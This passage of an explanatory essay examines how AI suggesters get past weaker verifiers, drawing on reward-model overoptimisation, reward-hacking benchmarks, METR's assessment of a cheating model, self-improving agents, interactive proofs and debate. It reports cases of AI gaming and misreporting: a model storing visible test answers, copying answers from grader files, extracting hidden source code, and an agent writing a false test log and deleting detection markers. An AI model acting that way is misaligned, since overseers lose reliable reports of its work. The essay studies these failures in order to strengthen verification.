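| Collect ten accepted plans and carry out the one with the highest score, if bad plans always score higher | 99.9% |
| Train the suggester on the verifier's verdicts until 20% of its subtly bad plans pass | 91% |
| Train the suggester until half its plans are good | 2% |
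| Train it until half its plans are good and 20% of the rest pass | 17% |

Drawing more plans keeps the share of accepted plans that are bad at 50%, because each draw is as likely to yield an accepted bad plan as an accepted good one, but the firm acts more often. With one draw, it has a 1% chance of carrying out a bad plan and a 98% chance of doing nothing. With up to 100 draws, the chance of carrying out a bad plan is 43%.

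Choosing plans by score is more dangerous if the plans that fool the verifier also look the most profitable, as deleting the backups did. If good and bad plans had similar scores, the share of bad plans would stay at 50%.

A firm that measured a false acceptance rate of 2% with last year's suggester can't assume the same rate for this year's, even if the verifier hasn't changed. Only a sound verifier, which accepts no bad plans, has a rate that doesn't depend on the suggester.

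### Trying again until something passes

Tasks vary in difficulty, which makes repeated attempts riskier than they appear in the table. Suppose the firm has 100 easy tasks, for which half the suggester's plans are good, and 100 hard ones, for which 1% are good. In both groups, one plan in 100 is bad but passes the verifier. After one attempt at each task, the firm has about 53 accepted plans, two of them bad. After up to 200 attempts at each, it has about 198, of which 51 are bad. Most of the extra attempts are on hard tasks, where an accepted plan is much more likely to be bad.

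Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured this with small programming tasks in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They let language models keep trying until a program passed a limited set of tests, then checked whether it was correct by running a much larger hidden set. For most models, they generated at least 200 programs per task in one collection and 50 in another.

Weaker models produced more programs that passed the limited tests but failed the hidden ones. If 80% of a weak model's passing programs are correct, more attempts can't raise its accuracy above 80%, so a stronger model that gets 85% right on the first attempt will always do better.

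Stroebl and colleagues also gave each correct program a value of 1 and subtracted up to 8 for each faulty one that passed. Even when computing cost nothing, the best number of attempts was often below ten. When the penalty for faults was large enough, the best number for some models was zero.

They make an exception for proof checkers. If a checker never accepts a bad proof, the worst another attempt can do is waste time.

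### Choosing whatever scores highest

Developers of language models often train a reward model, a network that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer, as a measurable proxy for what people want. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) asked how much a developer can optimise against a reward model before the answers get worse.

Because human ratings are expensive, "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and treated its scores as the truth. The paper used that model's preferences to train smaller proxies, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. It then optimised answers against the proxies using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n, which generates n answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest.

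With both methods, the true score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy's score kept rising. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the original. Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fitted the true score well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so the first formula gives the true score for any number of answers, n. For example, with α = 1 and β = 0.25, the true score is 0.83 with ten answers, peaks at 1 with about 148, falls to 0.81 with 10,000, and returns to its starting value of zero with about 24 million. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

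Larger proxies and more training data gave better true scores. When the model being optimised had 6 billion parameters, it reached its best true score at almost the same divergence as one with 1.2 billion, and the gap between proxy score and true score was almost the same. The comparison covered only these two sizes, so it is weak evidence against the idea that a bigger suggester always exploits a fixed proxy more.

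The usual penalty for KL divergence had the same effect as stopping training early. It did not raise the true score the model could reach at a given divergence.

Some newer methods drop the reward model and train the language model directly on people's preferences. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall with these methods, described by much the same formula.

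If a proxy can take only so much optimisation, the natural remedy is to train it on more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much this buys. In their mathematical model, the gain in true score is at most

$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

Here σ is the spread in quality among possible answers, K is the permitted divergence in nats, M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, and p is the share of answers that are relevant to a given question. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation can't raise the limit and may do damage.

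Suppose M is 300,000 and p is 1%. The logarithm is then 8.7, so there is no point in allowing more than 8.7 nats of optimisation. To make use of twice that, the developer would need about 1.8 billion comparisons, 6,000 times as many, and the largest possible gain would rise by only 41%. If the developer kept doubling the optimisation, there would soon be too few people to make the comparisons.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a judge of 70 billion parameters and proxies of up to 4 billion, and it explained between 97% and 99% of the variation. But they assume that the quality of answers follows a bell curve, which doesn't account for a plan that looks excellent and ruins the firm. Their limit therefore applies to how much an agent can gain, not to how much it can lose.

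A larger verifier isn't always harder to fool. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight public reward models on pairs of answers, one good and one designed to exploit the scoring. The models' average rates of preferring the good answer ranged from 68% to 84%. A model with 20 billion parameters did worse in most categories than some with 3 or 8 billion. This doesn't contradict Gao and colleagues, because they trained all their proxies the same way, while these eight models came from different developers.

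### Do stronger models exploit their tests more?

When the suggester is stronger, more of its plans are good, but it may also be better at finding the verifier's mistakes. Both effects have appeared in experiments on programming agents.

The clearest evidence that strength helps comes from *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), which tested agents on 30 large programming jobs, from a file reader to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests of each feature by itself, but hidden tests used the features together, as a customer would. For a database, the visible tests might check sorting and joining tables separately, while the hidden ones would do both in a single query.

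Every model passed nearly all the visible tests. Stronger models did much better on the hidden tests, so the gap between their two scores was smaller, though it never reached zero. Zhao and colleagues call this gap reward hacking. Some of it certainly was. For example, one 2,900-line "compiler" just stored the answers to the visible tests. But a weak model that can build each feature and can't fit them together will show the same gap without exploiting anything. The difference hardly matters to a firm that relies on the tests, since it gets broken software either way.

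More search did not reliably close the gap, and in several set-ups the worst gaps grew as the search went on. The gap was also larger for longer programs. Among the worst tenth of runs, it grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program length, although length explained only about a fifth of the variation. As agents get stronger, people give them longer jobs, which could cancel the improvement.

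*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) found something similar with five models playing games with deliberate loopholes. Most cheated more often in harder games. Telling them to obey the rules reduced the cheating but didn't end it. When models could remember earlier games, they tended to keep cheating once they had started.

How a model is trained may matter more than how strong it is. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models office-like tasks that contained shortcuts, such as a file of answers that the grading program had left in the workspace. Depending on the model, the share of runs with a shortcut ranged from zero to 13.9%. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share the same architecture and initial training, but V3 took shortcuts in 0.6% of runs and R1-Zero in 13.9%. R1-Zero's later training was mainly reinforcement learning, but the two models' later training also differs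 in other ways, so the comparison can't prove that reinforcement learning caused the gap.

Thaman repaired the tasks by removing stray files and closing similar loopholes. This cut the rate by 88%, and the models completed as many tasks as before. One model that had copied the answers from the grader's file solved the task without copying once the file was gone.

Models that almost never took shortcuts on the standard tasks did so more often on harder versions. A low rate of shortcuts on the standard tasks is therefore weak evidence that the rate will be low on harder ones.

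Two studies of smaller models are consistent with the concern that a more powerful suggester will exploit flaws in a fixed verifier. In the programming environment of *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), visible cheating appeared only above a certain model size, along with an ability to predict what the scoring program would accept. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) planted hints to the answers in mathematics problems and varied how much calculation a model needed to use them. The model learned to exploit the plainest hint within a few training steps, and each extra layer of calculation delayed this further. A model that has not yet exploited a flaw may therefore do so with more training.

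*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of such failures, doesn't combine the results into one curve of cheating against model size, because the models also differ in training, instructions and tasks. That seems right, so the storage firm can't look up whether a stronger suggester will help. It has to run the new suggester against the old verifier and check a sample of the accepted plans with a better method than the verifier.

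### Measuring GPT-5.6 Sol

When a strong model exploits its tests, even its ability becomes hard to measure. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, rates them by their time horizon. This is the length of task a model completes in half of its attempts, measured by the hours a skilled person would need. In June, METR (2026) reported on GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model that had helped a user find one of the bugs in Lean. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested on the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

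The time horizon depends almost entirely on what METR does with those attempts.

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not given |

If a model cheats on a 20-hour task, counting the attempt as a failure may understate its ability, because it might have been able to do the task honestly. Counting it as a success overstates its ability, because nobody has seen the model do the work. Leaving such attempts out removes the data on several of the long tasks that METR needs most. METR does not regard any of the three resulting figures as a robust measurement.

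The same runs can therefore give results that differ by a factor of more than 20, depending on a judgement about the verifier. Even the lowest figure is right only if METR caught all the cheating, because any it missed counts as success.

METR thinks the wording of the tasks and instructions also affects how often a model cheats, so the results don't show that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated because it was more capable than earlier models. They also don't show that it can do 270 hours of work. METR judged from other test scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

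METR found it somewhat reassuring that the cheating was so open, since this suggests that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. It would worry more if later models cheated much less, because they might have learned to hide it. A developer therefore can't tell from a falling rate of detected cheating alone whether models are cheating less or hiding it better. In November, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure.

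### Agents that rewrite themselves until they pass

A verifier checks a self-improving agent repeatedly. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes a practical version of Schmidhuber's Gödel machine that relies on tests instead of proofs.

The machine keeps an archive of programming agents built around language models. It repeatedly picks one, lets it edit its own code, and scores the new version on programming tasks. It also keeps some versions that score worse than their parents, since their descendants may do better. The agents' score rose from 20% to 50% on a test called SWE-bench, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on another called Polyglot. Improvements found with one language model also helped when the agents used other models.

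Some of the agents also got round their checks. One wrote a false log of running and passing its tests, then later read the log and took the result as real. The researchers asked the machine to fix this problem and scored it on not inventing results. In many cases it found a real solution, but in others it got a perfect score by deleting the markers that the scoring program used to detect invented results, although it had been told not to.

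The researchers noticed because they kept a record of every change. But the setup was as much at fault as the agent, because it let the agent edit the markers. If the storage planner wrote the log that proves its backups can be restored, it could produce a perfect log with no backups behind it, whether through cleverness or carelessness. The verifier has to gather its own evidence by restoring a file.

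*The Self-Improvement Problem* treats such failures as routine once an agent can predict its gate. Even an honest agent may get worse while its test score rises, as the storage planner did with its ten archives.

A fixed test has another drawback, which is that it stops being useful. When every version of the agent passes, the scores no longer show which is best. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues therefore built *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026), in which the evaluator improves along with the agent. It works as follows:

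1. The machine freezes the current evaluator and uses it to score new versions of the agent.
2. At a checkpoint, it compares the evaluator with challengers on a fixed set of examples whose correct answers are known.
3. It adopts a challenger only if the challenger is better by a cautious statistical estimate.
4. If it does, it erases every score that the old evaluator gave and starts scoring again.

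The gap between checkpoints doubles each time, so a run of 1,000 evaluations has only about ten checkpoints. This limits the work of rescoring old versions.

On programming tasks, the machine reached a higher pass rate than the best earlier method and used between 1.35 and 1.72 times fewer tokens. A panel of four AI reviewers accepted 40.5% of the scientific papers written by its best writer, compared with 21.8% for a writer trained against a fixed evaluator. On mathematical proofs, its best version had a higher average mark than a hand-designed system, 4.33 out of 7 compared with 4.07, but wrote fewer perfect proofs. *The Red Queen hypothesis*, from the University of Cambridge, also reports that the machine's graders were 9% more accurate on examples with known answers, and describes the work as preliminary.

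The result for papers is the hardest to interpret because the panel consists of AI reviewers, including one that the machine itself produced. A writer could raise its acceptance rate by writing better papers or by learning what AI reviewers tend to accept. AI reviewers in these experiments accepted AI-written papers up to 1.91 times as often as human-written ones, until Iacob and colleagues rewarded a new reviewer for catching the AI-written papers that the old one had accepted.

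An evaluator that improves is attractive because, like Bengio's guard, it could use additional computing power. But the fixed examples only reveal mistakes of the kinds they contain, and Iacob and colleagues accept that this limits what the evaluator can learn. In the programming runs, nine in ten of the accepted changes affected code that the agent and its reviewer shared, which makes progress easier but also makes the two more likely to miss the same mistakes.

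### When a weak verifier can check a strong prover

All these verifiers judge a plan by looking at some of its results. A weak verifier can do much better if the suggester has to supply evidence that is hard to find but easy to check.

The simplest such evidence is a short certificate. Suppose the firm wants to fit 5,000 files onto as few disks as possible. Finding an arrangement that fits on 40 disks may take an enormous search, but checking one takes only a few thousand additions, and even a very intelligent suggester can't get an overfull disk past that check. The formal proofs of the suggester-verifier agent are also certificates.

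The method works only if someone has stated the property exactly and the certificate is short enough to read. Many true claims have no known short certificate. For example, an arrangement on 40 disks proves that 40 are enough, but nobody knows a short way to prove, in every such case, that 39 are too few.

Interactive proofs extend the method to many of these claims by letting the verifier ask random questions. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the idea in 1985. One example is the sum-check protocol, which Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan devised a few years later.

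Suppose the firm has 30 disks, each of which may fail or survive. There are about a billion combinations, and the suggester claims that its plan loses a file in exactly 12,000 of them. Let g be a formula that gives 1 for a combination in which the plan loses a file and 0 otherwise. It uses only addition and multiplication, with no variable raised above the second power. All the arithmetic takes place modulo a large prime p, so that numbers wrap round on reaching p. The verifier can't add up a billion values, so it proceeds like this:

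1. The suggester sends a polynomial s(x). It claims that s(x) is the sum of g over all combinations of the other 29 disks, with the value for the first disk left open as x.
2. The verifier checks that s(0) + s(1) = 12,000.
3. It picks a random number r below p and puts r in place of the first disk. The suggester now has to show that s(r) is the correct sum over the other 29.
4. They repeat this for each disk. After 30 rounds nothing is left to add up, and the verifier calculates the last value of g itself.

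If the true total isn't 12,000, the suggester can't send the true polynomial, because it would fail the check in step 2. It has to send a different one. Two different polynomials of degree 2 agree for at most two values of x, so the false polynomial almost certainly gives a false value at r, and the suggester has another false claim to defend. The chance that a lie survives all 30 rounds is at most

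$$\frac{30 \times 2}{p}$$

If p is about 2^61, this is roughly 3 × 10^−17. The formula doesn't depend on the suggester's intelligence. Even with a million tries, a suggester would have less than one chance in 10 billion of succeeding. In 1990 Adi Shamir showed that methods of this kind can check any claim that a computer could settle with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it took.

The verifier's random numbers must be unpredictable, because a suggester that knew r in advance could choose a false polynomial that agrees with the true one at r. The suggester also has to add up the billion values, so the method can't help with a sum too large for it to compute. And, as with any formal proof, the result is reliable only to the extent that the firm's model of its disks is accurate.

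### Setting two AIs against each other

Most claims about the world aren't written as formulas. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018 that two AIs should debate such claims in front of a weaker judge. Suppose the suggester defends its plan with a 1,000-step argument that the judge can't follow in full. If a second, equally capable AI can point to a false step, the judge has to examine only that step.

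This works only if the critic can find the false step. Beth Barnes and Christiano later described obfuscated arguments, in which a long argument contains a mistake that neither side can locate. The critic may be sure the conclusion is wrong but unable to show the judge a specific error. If the argument has 1,000 steps and the critic picks one at random, it will almost always pick a sound one and lose.

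Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed prover-estimator debate in 2025 to deal with this. The prover divides its claim into smaller ones. The estimator only has to state how probable each one is, not find the false one. The prover then picks one and says whether the estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that smaller claim until the judge can decide the matter directly.

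Take the argument with one hidden mistake. The estimator gives each step a probability of 99.9%. The prover doesn't know where the mistake is either, so it can't pick out an estimate that is wrong by more than chance would allow. And if the steps are independent, the probability that all 1,000 hold is

$$0.999^{1000} \approx 37\%$$

so the argument fails to establish its conclusion, although nobody has found the flaw.

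This also makes it harder for an honest prover to succeed. If all 1,000 steps were true and the estimator was 99.9% sure of each, the argument would also fail. The theorem therefore assumes stability, meaning that small errors in the estimates don't change the conclusion. A prover with a true claim has to find an argument that tolerates such errors, for instance one that rests on several independent lines of evidence. Nobody knows how many of the claims that matter for safety have such an argument.

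The theorem also assumes that the judge is right about the simplest claims and that training makes each side play its part well. Most importantly, it assumes that the estimator has computing power comparable to the prover's. The judge can stay weak, but if the firm makes its suggester a thousand times stronger without strengthening the estimator, the theorem's guarantee no longer holds.
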